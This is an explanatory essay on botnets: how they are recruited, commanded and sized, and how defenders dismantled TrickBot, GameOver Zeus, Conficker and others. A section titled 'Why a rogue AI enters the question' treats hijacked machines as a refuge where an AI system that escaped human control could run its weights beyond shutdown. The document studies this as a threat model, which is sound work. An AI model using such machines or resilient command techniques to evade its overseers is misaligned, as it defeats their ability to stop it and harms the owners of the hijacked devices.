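# Botnets and hijacked machines as an alternative to physical havens for criminals and rogue AI

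## What botnets and havens offer an illicit operator

A botnet is a set of devices that someone has infected with malicious software (malware) and controls as a group without their owners' consent. Each infected device is called a bot, and it may be an office computer, a home router, a television box or almost anything else with an internet connection. Criminals have run botnets for more than two decades, and some states run them too. Because a large botnet's bots are in homes and offices across many countries, no single raid, power cut or court order can remove them all.

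Without a botnet, people who want to keep illicit equipment running have had to look for a haven, a place where the authorities cannot or will not act against them. Botnets seem to make havens unnecessary, because an operator can use hijacked machines in many places instead. Whether they really do is important for understanding criminals and spies, and now also artificial intelligence, since an AI system that escaped human control would need machines to run on.

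### Who takes part, and what they want from the devices

A developer writes the malware, and an operator sends commands to the bots. Customers pay the operator for access to the bots or for what they collect. The owners of the hijacked machines supply the hardware, electricity and connection, usually without knowing it. The U.S. Department of Justice said in *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* (2026) that the owners of computers in Sality, a botnet dating from 2003, typically didn't know their machines had become bots.

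One person can hold several of these roles, or a chain of businesses can divide them up. XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android television boxes, involved a long chain. Google and its partners dismantled it in November 2026, and Google traced the malware to the boxes' manufacturer, the Chinese company Videostrong. According to Google's findings, reported in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026), Videostrong sold access to criminal affiliates and loaded their software onto the boxes for them. Some of that software came from residential proxy services, which send a customer's traffic through household connections so that it appears to come from those homes. The families that bought the boxes to watch films and the proxy customers had no reason to know of each other.

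Older botnets had customers too, although the evidence is less direct. Torpig was a botnet that stole bank and credit card details in the late 2000s. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova et al., 2009) found twelve labels attached to the data that Torpig's bots sent in. The malware behaved the same way whatever the label, so the most likely explanation the researchers found was that each label marked a different paying customer's share.

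Customers who send spam want many hijacked machines, so that blocking one achieves little. Others want to install their own malware without having to break in themselves. According to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026), the only technical function of Sality's malware was to install other programs, and over the years its operator used it to deliver programs for stealing passwords, sending spam and relaying traffic. Bots can also flood a target with requests until it stops responding. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Sality's operator sent out a program that attacked a web forum where people were discussing the fighting around Kharkiv.

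Disguising the origin of traffic has become a large business. In one week of June 2026, investigators at Google counted 316 distinct clusters of hostile activity, some criminal and some espionage, behind connections they suspected of belonging to a single proxy network, NetNut (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks*, 2026). A hijacked processor can also do computing work for someone else. Europol found that customers of one botnet had bought access for cryptocurrency mining as well as for ransomware and webcam spying (ITPro, *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting*).

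### What a haven has to supply

Computers need electricity, a network connection and a building that keeps them dry and cool. An operator can buy all of these in most countries. A haven, which can be as large as a state, also has authorities who leave the equipment and its operators alone, whether out of sympathy, corruption, weakness or the lack of a law to apply. Bulletproof hosting companies, which rent out servers and ignore complaints and police requests, offer similar protection on a smaller scale, for as long as the country where the servers are located allows it.

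The owners of the hijacked machines provide the electricity, internet connection and premises for free. Tolerant authorities are harder to replace, and a botnet does so only indirectly. Police in most countries would gladly remove malware from their citizens' devices, but they would first have to find the devices and then deal with them in the homes of innocent people. Because the machines are dispersed, enforcement is slow and expensive, which for many purposes helps the operator as much as official tolerance would.

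This protection covers the bots, but it is less clear whether it covers everything else an operator depends on. In June 2026 the Dutch police and the country's National Cyber Security Centre took a botnet of at least 17 million devices offline by acting against 200 servers, all of which were in the Netherlands according to NCSC (2026). No police force could have collected the millions of infected devices, but the operator ran them from servers that the Dutch police could reach.

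### Four ways for a botnet to survive

Writers often call botnets resilient, and the word can refer to the infection, the operator's control, the service sold or the people behind the botnet. Any of these can remain after the others are lost.

A hijacked machine stays infected as long as the malware remains on it, but the operator controls it only while able to send it orders. On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike and its partners cut more than 15,000 Sality machines off from their operator, who could no longer use them. Little changed for the machines' owners, because the malware was still active and still had to be removed.

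Surviving infections can let an operator regain control of a botnet. In January 2009, Stone-Gross and colleagues took over Torpig's command channel and held it for ten days. The infected machines also carried Mebroot, malware that installed and updated other programs, and the criminals still controlled it. They used Mebroot to send out a new version of Torpig that got its commands elsewhere, which ended the researchers' control.

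Customers pay for a service, which can outlive the botnet that first supplied it. Google and its partners disrupted the proxy network IPIDEA in January 2026 and NetNut that July. After the IPIDEA disruption, Google Threat Intelligence Group observed that proxy sellers who lose their own devices become resellers, buying capacity from competitors. Their customers can continue much as before, using the competitors' hijacked devices. Counting the bots lost in such an operation therefore overstates the damage to the trade.

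Police dismantled the infrastructure of DanaBot, a malware operation, in May 2025, but six months later it was back with rebuilt infrastructure and new cryptocurrency wallets. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* attributed such returns to the lack of arrests. That seems at least partly right, since developers and operators who keep their skills, contacts and some of their money can build again. It also suggests a limit on what hijacked machines can do for a human criminal. A botnet can spread a criminal's equipment over a hundred thousand homes, but the criminal still has to live in one place, under one set of authorities. Havens have always existed in large part to make that place safe for the criminal.

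The following sections apply this fourfold test to the best-documented botnets and to the operations against them.

### Why a rogue AI enters the question

A rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues its own course outside human control, would have no body to arrest, but it would depend on hardware more than a criminal does. A criminal who loses a botnet loses income but can start again from a new laptop. An AI system can act only while a computer is running its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Whoever controls that computer's building, power supply or rental account can stop it.

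Such a system would therefore be safer on hardware that its opponents cannot switch off. A haven might provide it, if some government or criminal host were willing. Hijacked machines are the obvious alternative because using them requires nobody's permission. Under the fourfold test, the "people" would survive for nearly as long as the machines did, although stored copies of the weights could be run later on new hardware. The value of this alternative depends heavily on what the hijacked machines can contribute.

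### Internet addresses and computing power

Every bot has an internet address, which other machines use to reach its connection, as well as a processor and some memory. Operators who exploit the address need very little processing power or memory. A device used as a proxy only has to pass traffic along, and a cheap television box can do that about as well as a powerful workstation. Customers pay to look like an ordinary household. Google Threat Intelligence Group estimated that the proxy seller NetNut had at least 2 million devices, largely smart televisions and streaming boxes, which were very well suited to this use.

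A botnet of hijacked television boxes could give a proxy seller many internet addresses but be close to worthless for mining cryptocurrency or running an AI model. Those uses depend on how fast each machine's processor is, how much memory it has and how long its owner leaves it on. A few hundred hijacked servers in data centres might offer more useful computing than a much larger number of television boxes, but they would give a proxy seller very few addresses to sell.

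Bandwidth from many small machines adds up in a flooding attack because each bot can send its share without waiting for the others. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that the home connections in the Torpig botnet could together have sent roughly 17 gigabits per second, assuming 435 kilobits per second each, the median for American DSL lines in 2008. Computing power adds up this way only when the job splits into pieces that machines can finish separately.

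### Why headline sizes mislead

Reports on botnets usually lead with a number in the millions, which is very often a count of internet addresses. One device can appear under many addresses. In the Torpig takeover, researchers could count machines and addresses separately, which gave them an unusually good measure of how many addresses a device can appear under.

Torpig's bots looked for their orders at domain names that changed every week according to a fixed rule. Stone-Gross and colleagues worked out the rule and registered names before the criminals did, and from 25 January 2009 the bots reported to them. Each bot sent an identifier that the malware normally computed from details of the machine's hard disk, so the researchers could recognise a machine after its IP address had changed. They saw 180,835 identifiers. In 2,079 cases, other details sent with the identifier, such as the operating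 system version, changed between messages, which suggested that different machines could share an identifier. The researchers therefore counted each distinct combination of identifier and details as one machine, which gave 182,914. They then subtracted 114 that seemed to belong to other researchers and curious outsiders, which left 182,800.

Over the same ten days 1,247,642 addresses contacted their server, nearly seven for every infected machine.

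The main cause is that many internet providers lend each customer an address from a common pool and replace it later, in some cases every time the customer reconnects. One Torpig machine went through 694 addresses in the ten days. This practice varies widely between providers, so counting addresses distorts the geography of a botnet as well as its size. Germany had 325,816 of the addresses and the United States 158,209, but the United States had more infected machines, with 54,627 to Germany's 24,413.

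Counting addresses can also underestimate the number of bots, because several machines in one household or office commonly share a single public address. In one group of shared connections, Stone-Gross and colleagues found 9,336 bots behind 2,753 addresses. For Torpig, the overcount was much larger than the undercount, but that may not be true of other botnets.

Böck, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, give a simple way to estimate the number of devices from the number of addresses. If every device gets a new address after a time *r*, and an observer watches for a longer time *T*, each device will appear under about *T*/*r* addresses, so *A* addresses will correspond to about *A* × *r*/*T* devices. With daily changes, seven addresses in a week may be a single machine. The overcount therefore grows with the length of the observation.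 They measured this growth using harmless measuring devices that volunteers keep on their home networks, each with a permanent identifier. The address count was 14 per cent above the true number of devices over one day, about double the true number over a week and about five times the true number over 28 days.

Even a correct count of infected machines overstates how many an operator can use at a given moment, because some are switched off and some lose the infection. Torpig's median number of machines online at once was 49,272, a little over a quarter of the machines infected and about one twenty-fifth of the addresses. The gap between addresses and usable machines is wider for other botnets observed over longer periods. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) recorded 881,616 addresses in eight months for Hajime, a botnet of household devices, but its two estimates of the average daily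 size were about 14,000 and 18,000 bots. Europol linked more than 11 million addresses to Sality over the botnet's lifetime and put its peak at up to one million machines, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). The takedown in August 2026 cut off a little over 15,000. The same caution applies to the 19 million addresses associated with 911 S5, a service that sold access to hijacked home connections.

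Having many IP addresses is useful to a proxy seller, who can offer customers a new address each time a provider assigns one, but it doesn't help someone who wants computing power. The Torpig machine with 694 addresses was still one computer, available only while its owner left it on.

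## How a botnet is commanded and how defenders seize command

Every botnet needs a way for its bots to find their operator, and most takedowns try to block or take over that route. Operators have responded by hiding their servers, adding backup routes and, in some botnets, having the bots pass orders to one another.

### One server, and relays to hide it

In the simplest design, the malware carries the address of a command server, and each bot contacts it at intervals to collect orders. This design is fast and easy to maintain, but it gives defenders a single target. If police seize the server or its hosting company disconnects it, the bots keep contacting an address where nothing answers. The first versions of Zeus, malware that steals banking logins, used central servers. Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues report in *Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here* that defenders began routinely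 tracking and blocking those servers, which was apparently why a version without them appeared in September 2011.

Many operators keep several servers, so defenders have to disable them all at nearly the same time. Otherwise, one surviving server can send every bot the addresses of new servers, and the operator keeps control of the botnet.

An operator can also place relays between the bots and the real server. The bots have only the relays' addresses, and police who seize a relay may learn little more than where it forwarded its traffic. Emotet, which a later section covers, had several tiers of such servers. In the technique called fast flux, the relays are themselves infected computers, and the set in use changes constantly (KrebsOnSecurity, 2014). Dell SecureWorks (2014) observed one relay botnet of several hundred to several thousand machines, mostly in Russia and Ukraine, which its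 operators rented to other criminals. Removing individual relays achieves little because the operator has more. Defenders have to trace the traffic back to the real server or take over the domain name through which the bots find the relays.

### Domain names computed by a rule

Malware that contains a domain name is harder to cut off than malware with a fixed numerical address, because the operator can point the name at a new server whenever the old one is lost. Defenders can respond with a domain seizure, in which the registry (the organisation that keeps the records for an ending such as .com) changes where the name leads, often under a court order. If the name now leads to a server run by defenders, that server is called a sinkhole. The bots connect to it, and their IP addresses help internet providers find the customers whose machines need cleaning.

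Operators avoid depending on one domain name by using a domain generation algorithm, a rule that computes a long list of names, usually from the date. The bots and the operator compute the same list, the operator registers one of the names, and the bots try names until one responds. CryptoLocker, ransomware that criminals spread through the GameOver Zeus botnet, generated 1,000 names a day across seven domain endings, according to *Botnet Takedowns* (Addis and Garrick, 2014). Its operators needed only one working name, so defenders had to deal with all 365,000 a year.

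Because the malware contains the rule that generates its domain names, defenders can extract the rule and compute future names, as researchers did with Torpig. Some operators have tried to prevent this by making the rule depend on something nobody can know in advance, such as the day's trending topics on Twitter.

Each ending also has its own registry and its own law. Addis and Garrick describe how defenders dealt with this for CryptoLocker. U.S. court orders compelled four registries to redirect names under .com, .net, .org, .biz and .info. The British registry flagged the .co.uk names for manual review, and the Russian registry blocked those under .ru. As a precaution, court orders also made 20 American internet providers block the names. If the names were spread evenly, one uncooperative registry would have left the criminals about 140 usable names a day. The Conficker Working Group, covered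 in the next section, faced a much longer list.

### Messages on public sites and other fallbacks

Some malware checks a public website for a new server address when its usual servers fail. The operator posts a message that looks harmless, for example in a social media profile, and the bots extract the address from it. PoeLLM, the malware covered in the section on cryptojacking, uses a poem as the message. Defenders have to find the message and get the site's owner to remove it. If they miss one, the operator can regain control of the bots without owning a domain or a server that anyone has yet identified. Companies can't easily block the traffic, since their employees use the same sites.

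Other fallbacks leave no owner to serve with a court order. TrickBot, a botnet that ransomware gangs relied on in 2020, had a backup domain name on EmerDNS, a decentralised naming system with no central registry. It could also use Tor, a network that conceals where a server is. Risky Business' *Cyber Command and Microsoft pile in on TrickBot* suggested that TrickBot's operators had kept these routes in reserve because few businesses need Tor or EmerDNS, so a company can block both and cut off any bots on its network that depend on them.

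### Why a captured server does not give defenders the botnet

Signed commands usually prevent police who control a command server from ordering the bots to delete their own malware. The operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private one and puts the public one into every copy of the malware. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on an order, and the bots use the public key to check it. A captured server can still pass on orders that the operator signed elsewhere, or send nothing, but the bots will reject any order that the police write themselves.

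The private key need not be on any server that the bots contact. *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015) reports that the operators of GameOver Zeus used the key in a separate program for controlling their network. If police capture the equipment an operator uses to create commands, they may be able to issue a valid clean-up order.

*SoK: P2PWNED* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013) compared the protection in twelve variants of peer-to-peer malware. All but one encrypted their messages, but researchers could recover the keys and methods from the malware, so encryption did little to keep them out. Signing the commands gave real protection. Storm, a botnet that appeared in 2007, did not sign its commands, and in 2008 researchers demonstrated that anyone could make its bots run a program of their choosing. Three variants, including Zeus, signed their commands but did not mark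 each one as usable only once, so an outsider could not write new commands but could record a genuine one and send it again later.

### TrickBot in October 2020

TrickBot started in 2016 as a tool for bank fraud and had infected more than a million computers by 2020, according to CrowdStrike's *WIZARD SPIDER Update* (2020). It depended on command servers, which two overlapping campaigns targeted that autumn.

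On 22 September someone sent the bots a false configuration file. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that it gave the command server's address as 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses for itself, so a bot that accepted the file would look for orders on its own machine. The bots were sent another false file on 1 October. Around the same time someone added invented victims to the operators' database, raising the number of machines listed from 2.7 million to more than 7 million. The sender of the files clearly had inside access to the operation, and a week later KrebsOnSecurity (2020) relayed a report that it was U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyber force.

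Once a bot stopped contacting any server, whoever had disconnected it could not send it a second order. TrickBot's EmerDNS fallback also remained in place. CrowdStrike counted almost 10,000 downloads of the false file, about 1 per cent of a million machines, and called the result a short-term setback.

On 12 October 2020 Microsoft announced legal action to take Trickbot's servers offline, as Bajak (2020) reported in *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet*. By 18 October, according to Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020), the company and its partners had identified 69 servers and disabled 62 of them. The operators tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled 58 of those, bringing the total to 120 out of 128, or 94 per cent. In some cases Microsoft needed less than three hours to find a new server, settle the legal method and have the server shut down.

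The seven original servers still running were hijacked household and office devices, mostly routers. A hosting company can switch off a rented server, but an internet provider has to clean a customer's router without interrupting their connection. The security company Duo also noted that after Microsoft's first round, TrickBot still had a few servers in Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and Kyrgyzstan, beyond the direct reach of an American court.

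The operators replaced bots as well as servers. From 14 October, another group's botnet, Emotet, was installing TrickBot on machines Emotet had already infected. Intel 471's *That was quick* (2020) found fifteen new addresses in one of TrickBot's server lists, alongside two old ones and a Tor address. CrowdStrike judged the damage brief, but its data ended on 14 October, before Microsoft had removed most of the replacement servers. SecurityWeek reported that TrickBot samples sent out on 19 October listed new command servers that couldn't answer the bots.

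Microsoft said it aimed to disrupt TrickBot around the U.S. election of 3 November, and the action achieved much of that aim but did not destroy the botnet. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 victims after the takedown. TrickBot's leaders remained free and ran the botnet through 2021. They closed it themselves on 24 February 2022, after security products had become good at detecting the ageing malware and the Conti ransomware gang had hired several of TrickBot's senior members, according to The Record's *TrickBot gang shuts down botnet after months of inactivity* (2022).

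### Botnets without a central server

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each bot keeps a peer list of some other bots' addresses. It contacts those bots periodically to check for new orders and addresses. The operator gives a signed order to a few bots, and it spreads from bot to bot. If police disconnected thousands of bots, the rest could still reach one another.

Rossow and colleagues describe a peer-to-peer botnet as a directed graph. Each bot is a point, and an arrow runs from bot *u* to bot *v* if *v* is on *u*'s peer list. Defenders can partition the botnet by deleting arrows until it splits into groups that can't communicate. They can also sinkhole it by replacing peer-list entries until every live bot lists at least one sinkhole, a machine the defenders control, and no working bot it can reach. Sinkholing gives the network a centre again, under the defenders' control.

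They can do this because signatures protect the orders but usually not the addresses. A peer-to-peer network has to accept newcomers, and without a central authority to vouch for them, a bot can't reliably tell a newly infected computer from a researcher's.

Unlike partitioning, sinkholing lets defenders see which machines are infected and change tactics later. Partitioning a botnet takes it away from its operator, but it also leaves defenders unable to reach most of it. The drawback of sinkholing is that the sinkholes become conspicuously popular members of the network, so an operator can identify and attack them.

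In November 2012 eleven peer-to-peer botnets from four malware families were active. Rossow and colleagues built prototype attacks and tried them on the live networks, with these results:

| Botnet | How often a bot contacts its neighbours | Peer-list entries that one message can replace | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | Every 10 minutes | All | Fast-flux domain | Relatively easy to sinkhole |
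| ZeroAccess, version 2 | Every 256 seconds | 16 | None | Sinkholing feasible over time |
| Zeus | Every 30 minutes | 10 | Computed domain names | Difficult, and temporary unless defenders also take the domains |
| Sality | Every 40 minutes | 1 for each sender's address | None | Extremely resilient |

Kelihos bots favoured recently active peers and accepted new peer lists from unknown machines, so false entries spread on their own. Researchers had sinkholed two earlier versions, in September 2011 and March 2012, and the third had the same flaw. Zeus bots blocked any address that contacted them too often, so anyone attacking the botnet had to work slowly.

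Sality's bots scored each neighbour on whether it answered correctly, and only neighbours with low scores could lose their place on the list. The researchers' sinkholes earned high scores by behaving like perfect bots, but they could not displace real bots that also had high scores. The researchers found they could corrupt those bots' entries by sending messages with a forged sender address, but only on machines that accept connections from outside. Most bots sit behind a home router or firewall that blocks such connections.

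Sality's operator kept control until the operation of August 2026, more than thirteen years after the study. That fits the study's verdict on Sality, but a botnet's long life is weak evidence of a strong design. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived families in the study, although the researchers found it fairly simple to sinkhole. It may have lasted mainly because nobody had tried hard to sinkhole it.

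### GameOver Zeus in 2014

GameOver Zeus was the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, and the FBI blamed it for more than $100 million in losses. Its bots got updates from their peers. They also kept lists of up to 20 proxy nodes, selected bots that relayed commands and stolen data between the rest of the botnet and the operators' servers. If the peer network failed, the bots turned to a weekly list of 1,000 computed domain names across six top-level domains.

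Earlier attacks on the network had failed. One of the people behind the 2014 operation told KrebsOnSecurity (2014) that the defenders had not known about the proxies in the first attempt, so the bots could still reach the operators through them. The criminals studied each attack and strengthened the malware, but some features they added in haste later helped the defenders.

Caldwell (2014) described the sequence in *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks*. On 7 May Ukrainian authorities seized and copied command servers in Kiev and Donetsk. On 28 May the U.S. government obtained court orders allowing it to redirect the bots to a substitute server. Early on Friday 30 May police began seizing servers in seven countries, including Canada and Ukraine. Caldwell said seizures alone would not have been enough, because criminals can quickly set up servers elsewhere. The technical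 teams therefore attacked all three of the bots' routes over the same weekend.

Sandee and colleagues report that the teams took control of bots by sending them false peer lists. In one example, two sinkholes replaced a bot's ten peers. The proxy lists were harder to exploit because a bot switched to a new proxy only when it could no longer reach the old one, so internet providers had to help make the existing proxies unreachable. In an emergency, bots turned to computed domains. The teams took over these bots as well by working out the domain names in advance and pointing them at a web server that gave each arriving bot a new peer list prepared by the defenders.

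Caldwell announced on 2 June that more than 300,000 computers were free of the criminals' control. It is unclear what share of the botnet this was, because estimates of its total size varied widely. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* cited estimates of 500,000 to 1 million infected machines, while CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) claimed more than 2 million. In July the department's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* stated that all or nearly all active bots were communicating only with the substitute server. The number of infected machines fell by 31 per cent in a month, from 200,407 to 137,863, according to CRN's *DOJ*.

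Accounts differ on how hard the criminals resisted. Caldwell described countermeasures they tried in real time over the weekend, while the participant who spoke to KrebsOnSecurity was surprised that they did not fight back. The criminals failed to recover the network, even though Rossow and colleagues had rated it among the hardest to sinkhole. The researchers had written that success would require attacking the peer network and getting several domain registries to act. Microsoft and its partners disabled nearly all of TrickBot's known servers, but that botnet recovered. By contrast, the 2014 teams gave the bots somewhere else to report.

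Defenders have to keep working to retain control of the bots. The malware keeps generating new domain names as long as it is on a machine, but court orders expire, and Addis and Garrick ended their account by asking what would happen then. In November 2014 the U.S. government was still amending its injunction. By then ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, had helped get the .ru names blocked, so American internet providers no longer had to block them, according to a court order published by the U.S. Department of Justice.

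### What dispersed control costs the operator

Orders travel slowly through a peer-to-peer network. With a central server, every bot that is online gets a new order the next time it checks in. A Sality bot contacted its neighbours every 40 minutes, so an order could wait that long at each of the several steps it might need to reach a distant bot. That delay hardly matters for a spam campaign, but it matters much more if the operator has to respond to an attack already under way.

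Outsiders can also join the network and watch it. Rossow and colleagues placed their own machines, which they called sensors, among the bots and waited for bots to contact them. In 24 hours, 912,090 internet addresses contacted their sensor in the larger of two Sality networks. Asking bots for their peer lists turned up only 22,351 addresses, because those lists left out machines behind home routers. Both figures are counts of addresses, not machines. An operator running a botnet from a central server would not have given outsiders this view.

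Mistakes are also harder to repair. The makers of GameOver Zeus once released a version with a bug that stopped it from updating through the peer network. According to the participant in the takeover, they had to register some of the computed domains to get their own bots back. A bot behind a home router is especially easy to lose because nobody can contact it from outside. If every address on its peer list stops working and it has no fallback, it is cut off permanently.

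On 10 July 2014, six weeks after the takeover began, Dell SecureWorks found a new version of GameOver Zeus in spam emails. Its makers had dropped the peer-to-peer network and returned to central servers hidden behind rented relays. Infected machines found these servers by computing domain names with a new rule, which was also predictable. Researchers at Arbor Networks worked out the rule, took over some of the names and used them to estimate the new botnet's size, according to Help Net Security's *New Gameover Zeus variant steadily rebuilds downed botnet*.

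## How machines are gained and lost, and why Conficker persists

The makers of GameOver Zeus had to recruit new machines after losing their network. Other operators also have to keep recruiting, because a botnet constantly loses machines, even when nobody is attacking it.

### How operators recruit devices

Email attachments are one of the oldest ways to infect machines. The operator sends many messages, and some recipients open the attachment and install the malware. Malware can also be bundled with a program that someone installs on purpose, often a free or pirated one. Both methods depend on a person making a mistake, so they work better on office and home computers than on routers or cameras.

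Operators usually break into routers, cameras and video recorders over the internet. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, points out that manufacturers keep these devices cheap partly by saving on security. Many devices come with a default password that the owner never changes. The Mirai malware tries such passwords, and at its peak it was running on 200,000 to 300,000 devices. Its source code is public, so anyone can adapt it. ThaiCERT's *Hundreds of Mirai Variants Drive 24% Surge in Botnet Activity* (2026) described hundreds of versions in circulation.

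An unpatched flaw lets an operator in without a password. Software makers publish patches to fix such flaws, but announcing a patch also alerts criminals to the flaw. In 2025 botnet operators needed an average of 72 hours to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, according to Trend Micro's *The Industrialization of Botnets*. Worms, which are malware that copies itself between machines without anyone's help, can use flaws to spread very quickly.

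Some devices, such as the television boxes in the XCPE botnet, already have malware when their owners buy them. An operator can also pay for access to machines that someone else has infected, as TrickBot's operators could through Emotet.

### How operators lose devices

Antivirus programs find and delete some of the malware, and Microsoft sends its own removal tool with Windows updates. Patching a machine closes the hole the malware came through but does not usually remove malware already inside. A machine that is cleaned but not patched can catch the same malware again the next day.

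Botnets also lose machines when owners replace them or switch them off. A computer normally becomes available to the botnet again when its owner turns it back on. On many routers and cameras, however, the malware is only in working memory, so a restart removes it. If the device still has its default password, it may soon be infected again.

Operators also lose machines to each other. Any criminal can break into a device with a weak password, and versions of Mirai compete for a limited supply of such devices. Some malware therefore fixes the weakness it used to get in. One version of Conficker, the worm discussed below, patched the Windows flaw it had exploited but left itself a way to reinfect the machine.

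### A simple model of a botnet's size

Let *N* be the number of infected machines, *r* the number the operator gains each day and *k* the share of the botnet lost each day. The botnet's size then changes at the rate

d*N*/d*t* = *r* − *kN*

A small botnet loses few machines, so it grows. As it gets larger its daily losses rise, and growth stops when they equal recruitment. That happens when *N* = *r*/*k*, the botnet's steady size. If the botnet starts at some other size *N*₀, its size after *t* days is

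*N*(*t*) = *r*/*k* + (*N*₀ − *r*/*k*)e^(−*kt*)

The gap between the botnet's actual size and its steady size halves every (ln 2)/*k* days, however many machines the operator recruits.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operator gains 2,000 machines a day and loses 2 per cent of the botnet a day. The botnet settles at 100,000 machines, and its halving time is about 35 days. If defenders stop all recruitment but clean nothing, 50,000 machines will be left after 35 days, 25,000 after 70 days and fewer than 100 after a year. If they instead clean every machine in one day but recruitment continues, the botnet will be back to 50,000 machines after 35 days and 75,000 after 70.

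A takedown meant to shrink a botnet for good therefore has to stop recruitment. Cleaning has a lasting effect only if it permanently raises the rate of loss. Doubling *k* to 4 per cent would halve the steady size to 50,000, but this would take something like automatic updates, which work every day, rather than a single campaign.

The model needs a change for worms, because infected machines recruit others themselves. Suppose *M* machines are vulnerable, and each infected machine would infect *b* others a day if all the others were clean. As the worm spreads, more of its attempts reach machines that already have it, so recruitment is *r* = *bN*(1 − *N*/*M*). Setting this equal to the losses, *kN*, gives a steady size of *M*(1 − *k*/*b*) if *b* is larger than *k*. If *b* is smaller than *k*, the worm dies out.

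Cleaning every infected machine would end a worm for good, because none would be left to spread it, but a few missed machines could start it spreading again. A worm also keeps infecting machines after its operator has lost control of it or gone to prison, so taking over the command channel doesn't stop it from spreading, though it may stop a gang from infecting more machines by email.

### Mozi, a botnet that refills itself

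Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices, comes close to a real test of this. It appeared in 2019 and spread by itself through weak passwords and old flaws. In late 2023, either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent the bots an update that shut down the malware and replaced it. Many people described this as a complete takedown.

Mohammed and colleagues looked for Mozi again in 2025. They monitored blocks of internet addresses and accepted any connection from a scanning machine, so that Mozi bots would reveal themselves by attempting an infection. They also asked known bots for their peer lists. Over ten months they found an average of 12,501 infected machines a day, with little change. Earlier studies had put the daily average at 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022. The measurements do not show how far the botnet shrank in 2023, but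 by 2025 its size was within the earlier range.

Half of the individual infections lasted less than about 10 hours, and the mean was 49 hours. At that average, Mozi would need roughly 6,000 new infections a day to stay at 12,500. Many of these are probably reinfections that look new because a device gets a new identifier each time.

Nobody seems to be maintaining Mozi. The researchers found five versions of the malware and no new ones, and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022. Even so, the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014 around September 2025. The researchers suspect that old, vulnerable devices had joined the provider's network.

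Mohammed and colleagues concluded that Mozi's original operators could still revive the botnet. The bots are still passing on their last instructions, which tell them to report to a web address that is offline but still registered. Conficker's operators faced much more opposition.

### Conficker's spread

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released an emergency patch for a flaw that let an outsider take control of a Windows computer over a network without logging in. Criminals could already buy an attack on the flaw for $37.80, according to SRI International, a research institute that analysed Conficker. Computers that installed updates automatically were safe, but in January 2009 the security company Qualys estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

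Conficker appeared about a month after the patch. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the U.S. Department of Homeland Security, records how fast it spread. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour tried to break into addresses that SRI was monitoring, little more than the usual background from older malware. By nine the next morning, the rate had reached 115,000 an hour.

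The first version, Conficker A, could spread only through the Windows flaw. Version B, released on 29 December, also guessed weak passwords on shared folders and copied itself to USB sticks, which carried it onto computers it could not otherwise have reached. Some people saved their files to a USB stick before cleaning an infected computer, then reinfected the computer when they plugged the stick back in.

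Conficker was also hard to remove because it turned off Windows updates and several antivirus programs and blocked the websites of security companies. In the model's terms, version B raised recruitment and lowered the rate of loss. The British, French and German armed forces all had infections. F-Secure, a Finnish security company, put the peak at 15 million machines. Others thought that was too high, but nearly everyone accepted more than 5 million.

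### The fight over the domain names

Conficker's bots found their operators through a domain generation algorithm. Version A computed 250 domain names a day under five endings, including .com and .org, and version B used eight. As with Torpig, researchers worked out the algorithm, registered names before the operators could, and pointed them at sinkholes.

Registering the names cost money, and an earlier effort against another botnet had failed for that reason. In late 2008 the security company FireEye registered the names that a spam botnet called Srizbi would use, but it could afford to do so for only about two weeks, and the criminals regained control. In January 2009 a small company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 Conficker names a day, largely at its own expense. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how the company asked ICANN for help on 28 January.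 The following week ICANN, law enforcement officers, researchers and the companies that ran the main domain endings met in Atlanta. These companies agreed to block the names themselves, and ICANN waived its fees.

This alliance became the Conficker Working Group. Microsoft announced it on 12 February and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of Conficker's authors. By then the group had registered every name for the next ten days. China's registry, whose .cn ending was on version B's list, also agreed to block the names, more readily than the group had expected.

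The operators responded with version C, which researchers identified in late February. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day under 110 endings, most of them country codes. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the registries of more than 100 countries to help. Most agreed, although some wanted court orders or feared that blocking names would break their countries' laws. Piscitello concluded that blocking names does not scale, since the operators could lengthen the list far more easily than the defenders could recruit another registry.

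The longer list also made it harder for the operators to reach their own bots. Under the old system, a single name could reach every bot, but each version C bot tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day. One registered name would therefore reach about 1 per cent of the bots that day, and the operators would have needed about 100 unblocked names to reach roughly 63 per cent. Some members of the group thought the list was mainly a distraction, because version C bots could also pass updates directly to one another.

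On 10 and 17 March the group failed to register a name, and the operators used the openings to move more machines from the older versions to version C. In all, they moved nearly a million. Television and newspapers predicted a disaster on 1 April, but the day passed quietly, with all the names blocked.

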